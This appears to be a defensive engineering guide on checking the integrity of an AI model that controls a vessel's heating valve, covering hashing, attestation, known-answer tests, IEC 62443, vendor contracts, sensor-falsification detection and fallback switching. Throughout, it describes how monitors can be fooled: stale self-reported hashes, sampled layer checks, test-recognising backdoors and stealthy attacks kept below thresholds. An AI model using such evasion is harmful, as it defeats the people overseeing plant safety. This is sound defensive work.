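The size of the model limits how often the device can repeat the hash. The pendulum network with 769 numbers occupies about 3 kilobytes. A processor that hashes 10 megabytes per second can hash it in 0.3 milliseconds, so the vessel's device could check a model of that size before every command. Hashing a 1-gigabyte language model would take the same processor 100 seconds. If the device checks only once a minute, a changed model can send up to 60 commands before the next check, and the liquid can warm by 6 °C.

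Oesch and colleagues warn that a hash reported by an untrusted application "proves little". The correct hash is not a secret, so an attacker who controls the application can install a different model and keep reporting the old value. Self-reported hashes can still catch accidental changes, which are probably more common than attacks, but detecting an attacker requires a measurement made outside the suspect software.

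### Remote attestation

In remote attestation, a protected part of the device measures the software, signs the result with a key that ordinary programs cannot read, and sends it to another computer. Each request includes a new random number that the signature must cover, so an attacker cannot resend an old result. The protected part is often a trusted execution environment, a region of the processor that the operating system cannot read or modify.

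A correct answer is good evidence that the device was in an approved state when it took the measurement. Oesch and colleagues stress that this evidence applies only to that moment, and that a correct stored model does not prove that a later calculation used it. If the vessel's device answers once an hour, the model sends 3,600 commands between answers. Measuring the main processor also does not check an attached accelerator. Physical access is another weakness, and software alone can sometimes break the isolation. The Oak Ridge paper cites two attacks, CLKSCREW and Plundervolt, in which researchers defeated trusted execution environments by misusing the processor's power controls.

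In *AttestLLM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a way to attest large language models that do not fit into the protected memory. To stop resellers from replacing a device maker's model, they embedded a hidden signature in each layer. The protected environment checked a few random layers after every 100 tokens (word fragments) of output, which increased the time per token by about 8% to 9%.

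Checking only a sample of layers can miss changes. If an attacker changes 4 of 36 layers and each round checks 4, the chance of missing all the changed layers is 61% in one round and 0.7% over ten rounds. By the same formula, the chance of missing a single changed layer is 89% in one round and 31% over ten. The design also assumes that the operating system is trustworthy, but an intruder on a plant controller may already have compromised it. The vessel's model is small enough to check completely every time.

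### Test inputs with known answers

The checks so far compare software with an approved copy, so they accept a bad model that someone has approved. Known-answer tests examine what the model does. For the vessel, the engineers might store these test inputs:

- liquid at 80 °C and incoming liquid at 20 °C, for which the model should open the valve to 40%;
- liquid at 80 °C and incoming liquid at 14 °C, for which it should open the valve to 44%;
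- liquid at 92 °C, for which it should close the valve.

The device can run such a test between two commands, as long as the PLC program does not pass the test output to the valve. If the model stores information from earlier readings, the test should run on a separate copy so that it does not affect the model in use.

A correct answer to a test proves only that the model responds properly to that input on that occasion. A compromised device may recognise the test inputs and answer them correctly. Oesch and colleagues note that no finite set of tests can rule out an untested trigger, but they still regard behavioural tests as the main defence against a backdoor in an official release, because such a release will pass every check on the model's origin.

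The number of inputs limits how many of the possible input combinations can be tested. If the vessel's model reads only the two temperatures and has no memory, 1,100 values for the liquid and 300 for the incoming liquid give 330,000 combinations. At 1,000 tests per second, a test bench can try them all in five and a half minutes. A model with ten inputs of 100 values each has 10²⁰ combinations, which would take about three million years even at a million tests per second. Testing every combination of temperatures still wouldn't reveal a trigger that depends on the date.

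### Exact answers on an edge accelerator

It is hard to decide how closely an answer must match if the reference comes from a different computer. Suppose an office computer calculates a valve opening of 40.0% and the device's accelerator gives 40.3% because it rounds more coarsely. The engineers could allow a difference of 2 percentage points, but then an attacker could add almost 2 points to every answer and still pass the check. In the vessel, this would at first warm the liquid by up to 0.2 °C per minute.

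Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured the overhead of recomputing answers and the danger of such tolerances, though for verifying embeddings rather than controlling a plant. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that software can search for related passages. A device without an internet connection may receive passages with ready-made embeddings, and an attacker could supply false embeddings to manipulate the search. The device can detect this by recomputing the embeddings.

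The tests used a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, which was also running a language model. Verifying eight passages per second slowed the language model by 23% to 31% on the main processor and by 1.3% on a Hailo-8L accelerator. The accelerator recomputed all 1,745 passages in 3.4 seconds, compared with 72.9 seconds on the main processor, but running it at full speed slowed the language model by 35.6%.

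The tolerance check failed because the accelerator's 8-bit calculations differ too much from the more precise reference. The check compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. For untampered embeddings, the median was 0.917. To accept 99.9% of them, the check would have to allow values down to 0.784, an angle of about 38°. Within that tolerance, an attacker could displace the correct document for essentially every query in the analysis. In an attack on a system with a different embedding model but the same tolerance, the share of correct answers fell from 75% to 35%.

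Exact comparison avoids this problem if the reference comes from the same accelerator. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found that a Hailo-8L returned identical bits for 256 passages in five repetitions, with three batch sizes and after a program restart. They tested only one chip, so it is unknown whether a second Hailo-8L would return the same bits.

For the vessel, the engineers can therefore generate the reference answers on the device itself, immediately after approving the model, and store them elsewhere. If the device is already compromised at that point, the references will be wrong too. Exact comparison also helps because changing a weight often alters the last digits of many answers, even where the change is harmless. Coarse 8-bit rounding can hide these differences, so the engineers still need the hash. They also have to measure whether the test delays the valve commands, because a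 1.3% slowdown in a language model is little evidence that a controller will meet its deadlines.

### Models in the cloud

A plant cannot hash a model that runs on someone else's server. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models over the internet, mainly language models. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model in service was the one in the published safety evaluation. A model can change while its name stays the same. The identifier "deepseek-chat" pointed to a succession of models in ten documented releases over 19 months. The provider can also change the instructions, filters or routing around a model without changing the model itself.

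The hosting company Replicate identifies each model version by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available, which shows that fixed versions are feasible. But the hash comes from the host, so it helps against unannounced changes only if the host is honest and uncompromised.

Customers can at least test for changes from outside. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted language models every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the next token. These probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, so the test compared the averages of neighbouring 24-hour periods and flagged only unusually large differences. It found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers.

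The method would cost about $0.14 per model per year at the assumed prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. But no provider confirmed a change, and the test cannot distinguish a new model from new server hardware. Only 23% of the reachable services on one large gateway supplied the probabilities the test requires. A provider could also recognise the test query and answer it from an unchanged copy of the model.

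These studies concern general language models rather than industrial controllers. To check the vessel's cleaning forecast, the engineers could submit the same ten weeks of old plant data every day and compare the results. If the forecast changes, they have a reason to call the vendor. The risk of such a change is also a reason not to let cloud models control the valve, because the change could affect the valve long before the next daily test.

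### Integrity requirements in IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is the main series of security standards for industrial control systems, and part 4-2 covers individual components. *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026) is a draft amendment from CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, intended to align this part with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The draft's four security levels address casual or accidental manipulation (level 1), attackers with simple means (level 2), attackers with sophisticated means and industrial skills (level 3), and attackers who also have extensive resources and high motivation (level 4).

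| Requirement in the draft | Lowest level at which it applies |
|---|---|
| Check the integrity of start-up software before use | 1 |
| Check stored software and configuration, and record and report the results | 1 |
| Set outputs to a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation | 1 |
| Verify the origin and integrity of updates before installation | 2 |
| Protect the keys with which the supplier and the plant owner verify software | 2 |
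| Automatically notify someone of an attempted unauthorised change | 3 |

The vessel's device should meet at least level 2, because under the update requirement, a level 1 device does not have to verify where an update came from. Level 3 is preferable, because a mismatch could otherwise sit unread in a log for a week. The update requirement does not include rollback protection, so the engineers have to ask for it separately.

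They should also ask which files the integrity checks cover. CENELEC recommends that suppliers list the software and information that need checks, and explain anything they leave out. The model, the preprocessing constants and the accelerator settings should all be listed as needing checks. The list also matters for start-up, because the draft's requirement covers both boot and runtime software, but its acceptance criterion mentions only software relevant to booting.

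The inspection company Bureau Veritas assessed CIP against the standard, and Kumar and colleagues list file-integrity checks and signed updates among the requirements it met. In one test, the device had to reject a corrupted update before installation. Whoever builds a product on this certified platform is still responsible for automatic notification and predetermined outputs.

### What to put in the vendor contract

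The contract must cover changes that the plant cannot detect or prevent by itself. CISA and its partners say that a vendor should report any sign that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. That covers known faults, but an update can be dangerous before anyone has found a fault in it. The vessel's engineers should therefore also require notice, for example 30 days ahead, of any change to an item in the manifest. For a cloud service, a good starting point is the list of changes that Abraham and Bucknall want providers to disclose, which includes changes to system prompts, filters, data retrieval, routing and access to tools.

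The contract should also forbid installing updates without the plant's approval. A device can satisfy the draft of IEC 62443-4-2 by downloading updates automatically, announcing them, or installing them on request or on a schedule, so compliance does not guarantee that the plant chooses when updates are installed. An urgent security fix may justify a shorter notice period, but not installation while the model is controlling the valve.

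The contract should define precisely the operator's right to switch off the AI features. For the vessel, it should state that the operator can disable the model locally, without a vendor password or an internet connection, and that the PLC, the alarms and the operator's screen keep working after the model is switched off. CISA and its partners also advise asking whether the product can run on site without continuous access to the vendor's cloud. If it can't, an outage or an expired subscription could disable the model.

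Finally, the contract should permit the plant to run known-answer tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broader clauses about competing products. The contract should also require the provider to keep the previous version available until the plant has accepted the new one.

### Responding to a change, a mismatch or a missing check

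For an authorised change, the engineers first switch control of the valve to the fallback. They then install the update, compare every hash with the new manifest and run the known-answer tests. The manifest should reach the monitor by a separate route from the update, because otherwise anyone who can replace the model can also replace the manifest used to check it. The new model's output is then advisory only until the engineers have retested the bounds.

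An unexplained mismatch should immediately switch control of the valve from the model to the vessel's PID controller. The PID controller can hold 80 °C with some extra steam, so a false trip does little harm here. It may do more elsewhere, and Oesch and colleagues point out that isolating a healthy device can do as much harm as an attack.

The engineers should save the logs and a copy of the memory before restarting anything, because a restart can destroy the evidence. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis suggest checking first whether the configuration matches the manifest. If it differs, someone may have installed an update without telling the engineers. If it matches but the answers differ, the cause could be tampering, damaged storage, an undeclared software difference or a condition in which nobody has tested whether the model repeats its answers exactly. The engineers should not widen the tolerance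 to stop the alarm in any of these cases.

The engineers can restore an approved copy from an offline backup, but a matching hash after the restore does not show what caused the earlier mismatch. The model should not control the valve until they have found the cause. If they suspect an intruder, they also have to examine the rest of the device and its sensor data.

A check that returns no result is harder to judge, because a network fault and an attacker who blocks the check look the same. The time allowed without a result should depend on what the check protects and how often it fails for harmless reasons. For the vessel, the engineers might switch to the fallback if the local hash is missing for three minutes, since nothing outside the device should interrupt it. They might allow 24 hours without remote attestation if the local hashes still match and the process limits still work, and accept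 no updates during that time. Zhang and colleagues are stricter and halt the model as soon as an expected response is late. On the vessel, that would let anyone who can cut the network connection switch off the model, which is safe but wastes steam. After 24 hours, the fallback should take control even if everything else looks normal. Otherwise, an attacker could avoid attestation indefinitely by keeping the connection down.

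## Detecting manipulated data and a compromised device

A model can pass every hash check and known-answer test and still overheat the vessel if the readings it receives are wrong.

### How false readings mislead an intact model

Suppose an attacker controls the link between the temperature sensor and the PLC and subtracts a growing amount from each reading, starting at zero and increasing by 1 °C per minute. The model responds correctly to these false readings by opening the valve far enough to keep the reading at 80 °C, so the liquid's actual temperature rises by 1 °C per minute. The valve goes from about 50% to 60% open in 15 minutes, which the output limits allow.

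The liquid passes 90.5 °C after ten and a half minutes. A monitor that uses the same sensor still receives 80 °C, so it does nothing. Switching to the PID controller would not help, because it would use the same false reading. The heating stops at 95 °C, after 15 minutes, only because the safety system has its own sensor.

The Simplex architecture does not by itself protect against manipulated sensor data. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), a study of power grids, points out that such designs assume the monitor observes the true state. Engineers can allow for ordinary sensor errors by measuring how often they occur. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) argues that this doesn't work for errors introduced by an attacker, which are neither zero nor random. If random errors make a monitor miss one dangerous state in 1,000, an attacker who controls its inputs may be able to make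 it miss every one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robots, adds that a shared sensing failure can invalidate both the fallback and the check on the model's commands.

### Independent evidence about the process

The vessel's monitor already receives a one-way copy of the safety sensor's reading. It should apply the 90.5 °C limit to the higher of the two readings, so that lowering one of them cannot delay the switch. It should also raise an alarm when the readings differ by more than 1.5 °C, which is three times the largest ordinary difference. In the example, this happens within two minutes. The PID controller then needs to use the safety sensor's reading, since the other can no longer be trusted.

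Two sensors can agree and both be wrong. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* cites experiments in which independently written versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Sensors have a similar weakness if they share a network link or a manufacturer's software, because one intrusion may reach both. The safety sensor's separate wiring removes the shared network link.

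A physical model makes the attacker's task harder, because the false readings must also fit what the valve is doing. With the valve 50% open, the heat balance predicts that the liquid will warm by 1 °C per minute, but the false reading stays flat. The mismatch is ten times the normal variation of 0.1 °C per minute, so a CUSUM (the running sum of small deviations) with a threshold of 8 would raise an alarm at its first reading.

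If the physical model is learned from plant data, an attacker can target it too by corrupting that data. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues assume that an attacker can alter up to 10% of the records used to retrain their learned model of the water testbed, so they pair it with a separate mass balance. They calculate the balance from valve and pump states read over the network and cross-check it against a flow meter. The cross-check matters because the attacker in their scenario can also inject network traffic.

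The monitor can also make a small change and look for its effect. If it opens the vessel's valve by another 5 percentage points for two minutes, the liquid should warm by about 1 °C. Replayed readings from yesterday would not show this rise, but an attacker who can calculate the expected response could fake it. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* applies a related test to power grids.

Network and access logs show who logged in, which computer sent a command and when a program changed. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, argue that earlier methods could not separate faults from attacks accurately because they relied on physical laws or measurements. Their semi-automatic method combines measurements with computer logs from small power sources connected to the grid. They tried it on five cases, including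 false data, system faults and corrupted memory. The results show that the method can work, but five cases are too few to estimate how often it is wrong. The vessel's device should send its log entries to another computer immediately, because an intruder could delete or change the local copy.

### An attack on a simulated reactor

Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues (2011), in *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*, tested both detection and an automatic response on a simulated chemical reactor. The reactor normally runs at 2,700 kilopascals (kPa) and becomes unsafe above 3,000 kPa. They first falsified one sensor at a time to find out which ones mattered. When they made the pressure sensor report its minimum value, the controller closed down the valve that releases gas, and the pressure passed 3,000 kPa after about 20 hours. Neither false values from the other two sensors nor blocking data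 for 20 hours made the reactor unsafe. A plant with a small security budget should therefore protect the pressure sensor first.

The detector used a simplified, linear model of the reactor to predict each reading, and applied a CUSUM (cumulative sum) test to the differences between the predicted and actual readings. Cárdenas and colleagues set high alarm thresholds, but the detector still caught the attacks within a couple of hours. After an alarm, the controller received the model's estimate instead of the suspicious reading. In one test, the attacker halved the pressure reading, and the pressure reached 3,000 kPa 23.2 hours into the run when the controller kept using the false reading. With the substitution enabled, the detector raised an alarm at 10.7 hours and the reactor stayed safe.

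They then examined the effect of responding to a false alarm. The high thresholds produced no false alarms in 1,000 attack-free runs of 40 hours each, so the researchers cut the thresholds to a tenth, which produced 220 false alarms across the three sensors. The highest pressure after any of these was 2,794 kPa, compared with 2,757 kPa in normal operation, so responding unnecessarily did almost no harm.

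They also simulated an attacker who knows the model and the thresholds and keeps every deviation just small enough to avoid an alarm. These attacks evaded the detector, as designed, but the pressure stayed below 3,000 kPa. The most effective strategy started with tiny falsifications and made the large ones at the end.

These results depend on an unusually resilient reactor, which behaves almost exactly as the linear model predicts and takes at least ten hours to become unsafe under attack. The researchers warn that many large control systems are less resilient, and they intend the estimate only as a stopgap until a person takes over. The vessel's engineers have 150 seconds rather than ten hours. An estimate would also miss a drop in the inflow of cold liquid, because the vessel doesn't measure that inflow. The safety sensor is therefore a better substitute for a suspicious reading.

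### How far an undetected attacker can push the process

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) evaluates detectors against an attacker who adapts to every threshold. It measures how far this attacker can push the process in a given time, and compares that with the average time between false alarms. Of two detectors with the same false-alarm rate, the better one keeps the attacker from pushing the process as far. The usual measure, the share of attacks detected, is meaningless for such an attacker because it is always zero.

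They applied this measure to a room-sized water treatment testbed. In one test, the attacker falsified the level reading for a tank that overflows 0.3 metres above its high-level mark. A detector that judged each reading separately could prevent an overflow only with a threshold so low that it caused many false alarms. A CUSUM prevented it with one false alarm every 170 minutes. That is still more than eight a day, and the estimate is based on about three alarms in an eight-hour run.

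The accuracy of the physical model matters as well. In another test, the attacker tried to push the water's pH below 5, where the acid damages the filters. This took less than three minutes with a linear model in the detector and more than five with the best nonlinear one, but neither model prevented it indefinitely. Urbina and colleagues found, using data from a working US water utility with more than 100 PLCs, that a model of several related signals allowed less manipulation than a model of one signal, assuming that the attacker controls only one of them.

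The same comparison is possible for the vessel. Holding the liquid 60 °C above the incoming liquid requires a 40% opening, so each degree of hidden overheating requires about 0.67 percentage points more opening. In the heat balance, each hidden degree appears as 0.067 °C per minute of missing warming. Both tests below produce a false alarm about once every 13 days on average.

| Test of the heat balance | Mismatch the attacker can sustain | Hidden overheating |
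|---|---|---|
| Each reading separately, threshold of 3.9 standard deviations | 0.39 °C per minute | 5.8 °C |
| CUSUM, threshold of 8 | 0.05 °C per minute | 0.75 °C, briefly up to 1.5 °C |

The figures assume independent readings and an exact heat balance. In practice the inflow varies, so suppose the engineers have to accept a lasting mismatch of 5 percentage points. An attacker who has also falsified the copy of the safety sensor's reading could then hide an error of up to 7.5 °C within the bounds. At that limit, the liquid would be at 87.5 °C, which may spoil the product, and at the fastest rise it would reach the trip temperature in 75 seconds instead of 150.

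A detector can limit the harm an attacker does only while some of the data it checks is genuine. Urbina and colleagues note that an attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators can report readings that match the detector's predictions exactly while driving the process into any state. Only the separate safety system and physical limits, such as the size of the heating pipe, would then protect the vessel.

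Manipulating actuators alone is harder to hide. Urbina and colleagues simulated a power grid in which an attacker altered the commands to a generator. A controller that responded only to the present error allowed a large, lasting deviation from the grid's frequency of 60 hertz. A controller that also added up past errors, as a PID controller does, brought the frequency back, although the temporary deviation could still be large. Adding up past errors gave no lasting protection against false sensor data, because the controller then corrects towards the wrong value.

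### Isolating the monitor from the model's software

An intruder who reaches the software around the model may also try to disable the monitor. That software is often a general-purpose operating system with many outside libraries and a network connection, so it gives an intruder more ways in than a small control program does. Nesti and colleagues kept the monitor separate from this software in their pendulum experiment, and did the same on a four-wheeled rover in work first released in September 2025.

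A hypervisor, software that divides one computer into separate virtual machines, created two isolated domains on a single board. The AI domain ran the neural network and had the camera and the internet connection. The safe domain had no internet access. It ran the monitor, and it alone controlled the motors and the laser scanner that measures distances. The domains exchanged data through two one-way memory buffers, so the AI domain could propose a speed but not send it to the motors.

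The monitor checked distances every 100 milliseconds. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor capped its speed first at 1.5 metres per second and then at 1, and finally stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond period.

The simulated attack used the AI domain's network connection to double the neural network's output, which raised the rover's top speed from 1 to 2 metres per second. The rover swerved more than usual, and the monitor capped its speed in the bends and on part of the straight section. The rover still finished the course of about 20 metres without a collision or a safety stop.

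This shows that a separate monitor can contain bad commands, but the test was mild. Nesti and colleagues concede that the manipulation may not be a proper cyberattack. They built in the means of doubling the output, and nobody tried to break through the hypervisor or falsify the laser scanner's data. They had also kept the side distances small to avoid unnecessary stops in a narrow corridor, partly because the network could not normally exceed 1 metre per second. The attack doubled that limit, and one successful run does not show that the distances are sufficient at 2 metres per second. Three of the researchers have financial ties to Accelerat, the company behind the hypervisor.

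A single board makes sense for a rover, where space and power are scarce, but the vessel's engineers have room for a second computer. The monitor on that computer should accept only valve requests and status data from the model's device, and no message from that device should be able to change the monitor's limits or program.

### Telling drift from an attack

Drift, a broken sensor and an attack can produce the same readings. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) simulates four oil wells with 15 instruments, using the same range of sizes for faults and attacks. A single sensor drifting because of a fault is statistically similar to one that an attacker shifts slowly. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) finds that faults and attacks can also hide each other when they occur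 together, and that they are hard to separate using only the data that reaches the control station. To tell them apart, someone may have to go to the vessel and compare the sensor's local display with the value in the PLC.

| Evidence | More typical of drift or a fault | More typical of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Follows weather, wear or maintenance | Follows an unexplained login or program change |
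| Readings affected | One sensor, or several with a common physical cause | Several that share a network link |
| Local display and PLC value | Agree | Differ |
| Software and settings | Match the approved manifest | A file hash or alarm threshold has changed |

None of these signs is conclusive. A technician may log in on the day a sensor breaks, and a patient attacker can imitate the slow effect of deposits. The oilfield study therefore assigns a probability to each cause, compares actions such as maintenance, escalation or review by an analyst, and chooses the one with the lowest expected cost.

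If the temperature is rising, the engineers cannot wait for that analysis before acting. Their first response should depend on what they can no longer trust, whatever the cause. If the two temperature sensors disagree, the PID controller takes over, using the safety sensor's reading. If the PLC may be compromised, its PID program may be too, so the safe choice is to shut off the heating through the safety system.

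These steps are easy to reverse, but a repair based on the wrong diagnosis may not be. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2025) warns that confusing a fault with an attack can lead to corrections that worsen the damage. If engineers mistook an attacker's false readings for drift, they might retrain the model on them and make the error permanent. Recalibration and retraining should wait until someone has established the cause.

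### When an attacker triggers the fallback on purpose

A monitor that reacts to suspicious data gives attackers another way to interfere. Because the vessel's monitor uses the higher of two temperatures, an attacker can take control away from the model by falsifying just one reading as 91 °C. Oesch and colleagues raise the same problem with tamper alarms, which an attacker could set off to shut down a satellite or a heart monitor at a critical moment.

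The harm a false reading can do by triggering the fallback depends on what the fallback does. *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G* (2026), on future mobile networks, describes a forged switch to a non-AI mode as mainly a "denial-of-benefit attack", in which the operator loses the advantage of the AI but the service continues. The vessel likewise loses some steam while the PID controller keeps production running. If the only fallback were a shutdown, the same false reading would stop the plant.

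The monitor can also check a reading against a second signal. The safety sensor still shows 80 °C, and the liquid cannot have warmed by 11 °C in a second, so the 91 °C reading is almost certainly false. But if the monitor always waited until both sensors exceeded 90.5 °C, an attacker could prevent a necessary fallback by holding one reading low. The mobile-network study notes that suppressing a valid command can matter as much as forging one, and recommends a fallback that the device can start locally when communication fails.

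The engineers should therefore require confirmation only where waiting is harmless or the response is disruptive. A drift alarm can wait for a second signal, as can a planned shutdown after a drift alarm. Either sensor alone should be able to trigger the temperature limit, because a needless switch to the PID controller causes little disruption and a missed one could trip the vessel. The safety system's own trip should never wait for confirmation from the monitor.

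Repeated trips should raise a separate alarm. If false trips occur about once a month on average and independently of each other, the chance of three or more in a given week is about 0.2%. After three trips in a week, the plant should therefore stay on the PID controller, and operators should treat the case as a possible compromise. Otherwise an attacker could keep switching control back and forth, or annoy the operators until they raise the limit or turn off the monitor.

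The investigation can also give an intruder further access. *Safety Graph* (2026) models an attack on a chemical reactor by an intruder who has reached a PLC but cannot reach the workstation engineers use to program it. A safety check then brings the workstation online, and the intruder can use it to load a malicious program. At the vessel, the engineers should start their checks from a clean computer on a separate network connection and keep the programming workstation disconnected until they know the PLC is sound.

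## Choosing the fallback and switching to it

When the monitor stops the model from controlling the valve, the vessel's engineers can hold the last output, use a preset output, run the PID controller, load the previous approved model, put a person in charge or shut off the heating. They need several of these fallbacks because one that is right for a crashed model can be wrong for a false temperature reading.

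### Six possible fallbacks

Holding the last output suits short gaps in a slow process. If the model crashes while the valve is 40% open, the liquid stays near 80 °C as long as the inflow doesn't change. But if the last command was 65%, the liquid warms by 2.5 °C per minute at first and reaches the 95 °C trip in under eight minutes. The vessel's PLC program therefore holds the last output for at most three seconds.

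A preset output doesn't depend on what the model last did. Closing the heating valve stops overheating as long as the valve still moves. But the liquid then cools by about 4 °C per minute, so its temperature leaves the normal range in little more than a minute and the product may spoil. The safe preset depends on the equipment. For example, a pump that supplies oil to a turning bearing should keep running.

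The PID controller keeps measuring and correcting, so it can continue production for months. It needs an accurate temperature reading, a working valve, an uncompromised PLC and a process that is still in the recoverable region. Its settings must also suit the current process. If an engineer last tuned it for another product, it may make the temperature swing, and nobody will notice that the settings are unsuitable while the model is in control.

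Returning to the previous approved model is a good remedy for a bad update, since the plant has already run that model under the same conditions, but it doesn't help when the process itself has changed. Suppose deposits have raised the valve opening needed for 80 °C to 46%. The current model was trained on data in which 44% was enough, so it opens the valve 2 percentage points too little. The previous model was trained on older data in which 41% was enough, so switching back to it increases the error to 5 percentage points. An older version may also contain the security flaw that the update was meant to fix. Loading and checking it takes minutes, so the PID controller has to operate the valve in the meantime.

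Manual control works if the process is slow and somebody on shift has practised it. The operator can move the valve from the screen, or at the vessel if the screen may be showing false data. An operator can manage slow changes in this vessel but can't react in time to the fastest temperature rise.

Shutting off the heating is safe for the vessel at any time, and it is the only choice if the control valve sticks or the PLC may be compromised. In either case, the safety system closes its own shut-off valve. In other processes, shutting down can cause harm. A liquid may solidify in the pipes, and shutting down a power grid cuts off hospitals. Even at the vessel, every shutdown leads to a restart from cold, when the 70% cap on the valve does not apply and the liquid can warm at the full 0.1 °C per second.

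### Outputs for a device that can no longer control anything

Most of these fallbacks run on the PLC, so they stop working if it fails. IEC 62443-4-2 requires devices such as PLCs to set their outputs to a predetermined state when they cannot keep operating normally. That state may be an unpowered output, the last good value or a fixed value.

The standard leaves the choice to the plant, so the engineers have to check how the vendor has configured each output. If the vessel's output module holds the last value by default, a crash could leave the valve 65% open. The engineers should set the module to output 0 instead, and fit a valve that a spring closes when power or compressed air fails.

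A device that meets this requirement still needs the monitor, because a model that has drifted still sends a fresh, valid number every second. The device is operating normally by any technical measure, so it never switches to its predetermined output.

### Which trigger calls for which response

The engineers should decide all responses in advance, because ten seconds is too short to discuss them. The time limit in the table is the longest the model may keep control after the trigger condition arises.

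| Trigger | Response | Time limit | Who may restore AI control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reads 90.5 °C | Close the valve, then PID | 10 seconds, including sensor lag and valve travel | Control engineer, once the cause is known |
| No valid output from the model | PID | 3 seconds | Shift supervisor, after a restart and known-answer tests |
| PLC corrects ten commands within a minute | PID | 1 second after the tenth | Control engineer |
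| Sensors differ by more than 1.5 °C | PID, using the safety sensor | 3 seconds | Control engineer, after a sensor check |
| Unexplained hash mismatch | PID | 1 second after the check | Control engineer and security officer together |
| Local hash missing | PID | 3 minutes | Control engineer |
| Remote attestation missing | PID | 24 hours | Security officer |
| Drift alarm | Investigation, then PID if nobody can explain it | One 8-hour shift | Process engineer |
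| Someone on shift switches the model off | PID | 1 second | Shift supervisor |
| PLC may be compromised | Safety system shuts off the heating | As soon as anyone suspects it | Plant manager, after an independent check of the PLC |
| Safety trip at 95 °C | Heating stays off | 20 seconds | Plant manager, after a period on PID |

The time limits depend on how urgent the danger is. An overheated vessel needs an immediate response, while deposits that have built up over months can be dealt with at the end of a shift. Anyone may take control away from the model, but fewer people may give it back, because a mistaken switch to PID wastes some steam, while a mistaken return to the model can start the 150 seconds again.

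The device running the model can also provide a trigger for the fallback. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a learned component report an "unknown" or "degraded" status when its inputs or operating conditions no longer meet its stated assumptions. The monitor can switch to PID when it receives such a report, but it cannot rely on receiving one, because a model that is wrong but has high confidence scores will not send it, and neither will a compromised device.

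### The switch, step by step

Suppose the periodic check finds a hash mismatch while the liquid is at 80.5 °C and the valve is 43% open. The process is in good condition, so the aim is to change controllers without disturbing it.

1. **Freeze.** The monitor blocks further commands from the model and holds the valve at 43%.
2. **Initialise.** The PID controller adopts the present valve position as its starting point.
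3. **Transfer.** The PID controller takes over the valve and starts correcting.
4. **Alarm.** The operator's screen shows which controller is active and which trigger caused the switch.
5. **Log.** The monitor records the time, the trigger, both temperatures, the valve position and the model's recent inputs and outputs, and sends a copy to another computer.

The first three steps take a fraction of a second. Initialising is the one that engineers most easily get wrong, because a PID controller remembers past errors. Leaving out its response to the speed of change, the vessel's controller calculates

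opening = 4 × (80 − temperature) + I,

where I is the accumulated part. For every minute that the liquid is 1 °C too cold, I grows by 0.5 percentage points. To begin at the present 43%, the controller needs

I = 43 − 4 × (80 − 80.5) = 45.

Its first output is then 4 × (−0.5) + 45 = 43%, and the valve does not move. Engineers call this a bumpless transfer. If the integral term had started at zero, the first output would have been −2%, and the valve would have slammed shut.

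The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the idle PID program keeps adding up errors while the model holds the liquid half a degree below the setpoint. I grows by 15 percentage points an hour, rising from 40% to 100% in four hours, and the next false trip opens the valve almost fully. To prevent this, the idle controller can recalculate I from the actual valve position in every cycle, so that it is always ready to take over.

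A bumpless transfer is the wrong choice when the liquid is already too hot. If the valve is fully open at 90.5 °C, the same formula gives I = 142, and the PID controller begins with a fully open valve. About a minute later the liquid reaches 95 °C with the valve still roughly 75% open, and the vessel trips. For this trigger the monitor has to close the valve first and start the PID controller later. The worst case then looks like this:

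| Time | Event | Highest liquid temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Liquid passes the switch limit | 90.5 °C |
| 3 seconds | Sensor registers it | 90.8 °C |
| 4 seconds | Monitor receives the reading | 90.9 °C |
| 6 seconds | Monitor confirms it, blocks the model and orders the valve shut | 91.1 °C |
| 10 seconds | Valve is closed | 91.5 °C |
| Shortly afterwards | Hot metal releases its stored heat | 94.5 °C |
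| A few minutes later | PID controller takes over | 85 °C |

The remaining 0.5 °C below the trip covers the ordinary difference between the sensors. At 85 °C the controller starts with the valve closed and I = 20, then opens the valve as the liquid cools. By the simple heat balance used so far, the temperature dips to about 76.5 °C and then climbs back to 80 °C, so it stays within the normal range.

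### Returning control to the model

Using the same limit to switch to the fallback and back to the model causes rapid switching. Suppose the model keeps sending a valve command of 65%, and the monitor returns control to the model whenever the temperature is below 90.5 °C. The monitor closes the valve at the limit, the liquid cools slightly, the model opens the valve again, and the liquid warms back up to the limit. This cycle could repeat hundreds of times a day. The valve wears out, the product stays far too hot, and the vessel repeatedly uses up the margin that the engineers calculated for rare emergencies.

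The return limit should therefore be well inside the normal range. For the vessel, both sensors have to read between 78 and 82 °C. The pendulum experiment used a similar gap.

Separate limits are not enough if the fault comes and goes. If a model goes wrong only at low inflow, it will overheat the liquid and the PID controller will take over the valve. As soon as the PID controller has restored 80 °C, the model will meet the conditions for resuming control, so the cycle could repeat several times an hour. A minimum dwell time prevents this by keeping the fallback in control for a set period, regardless of the readings.

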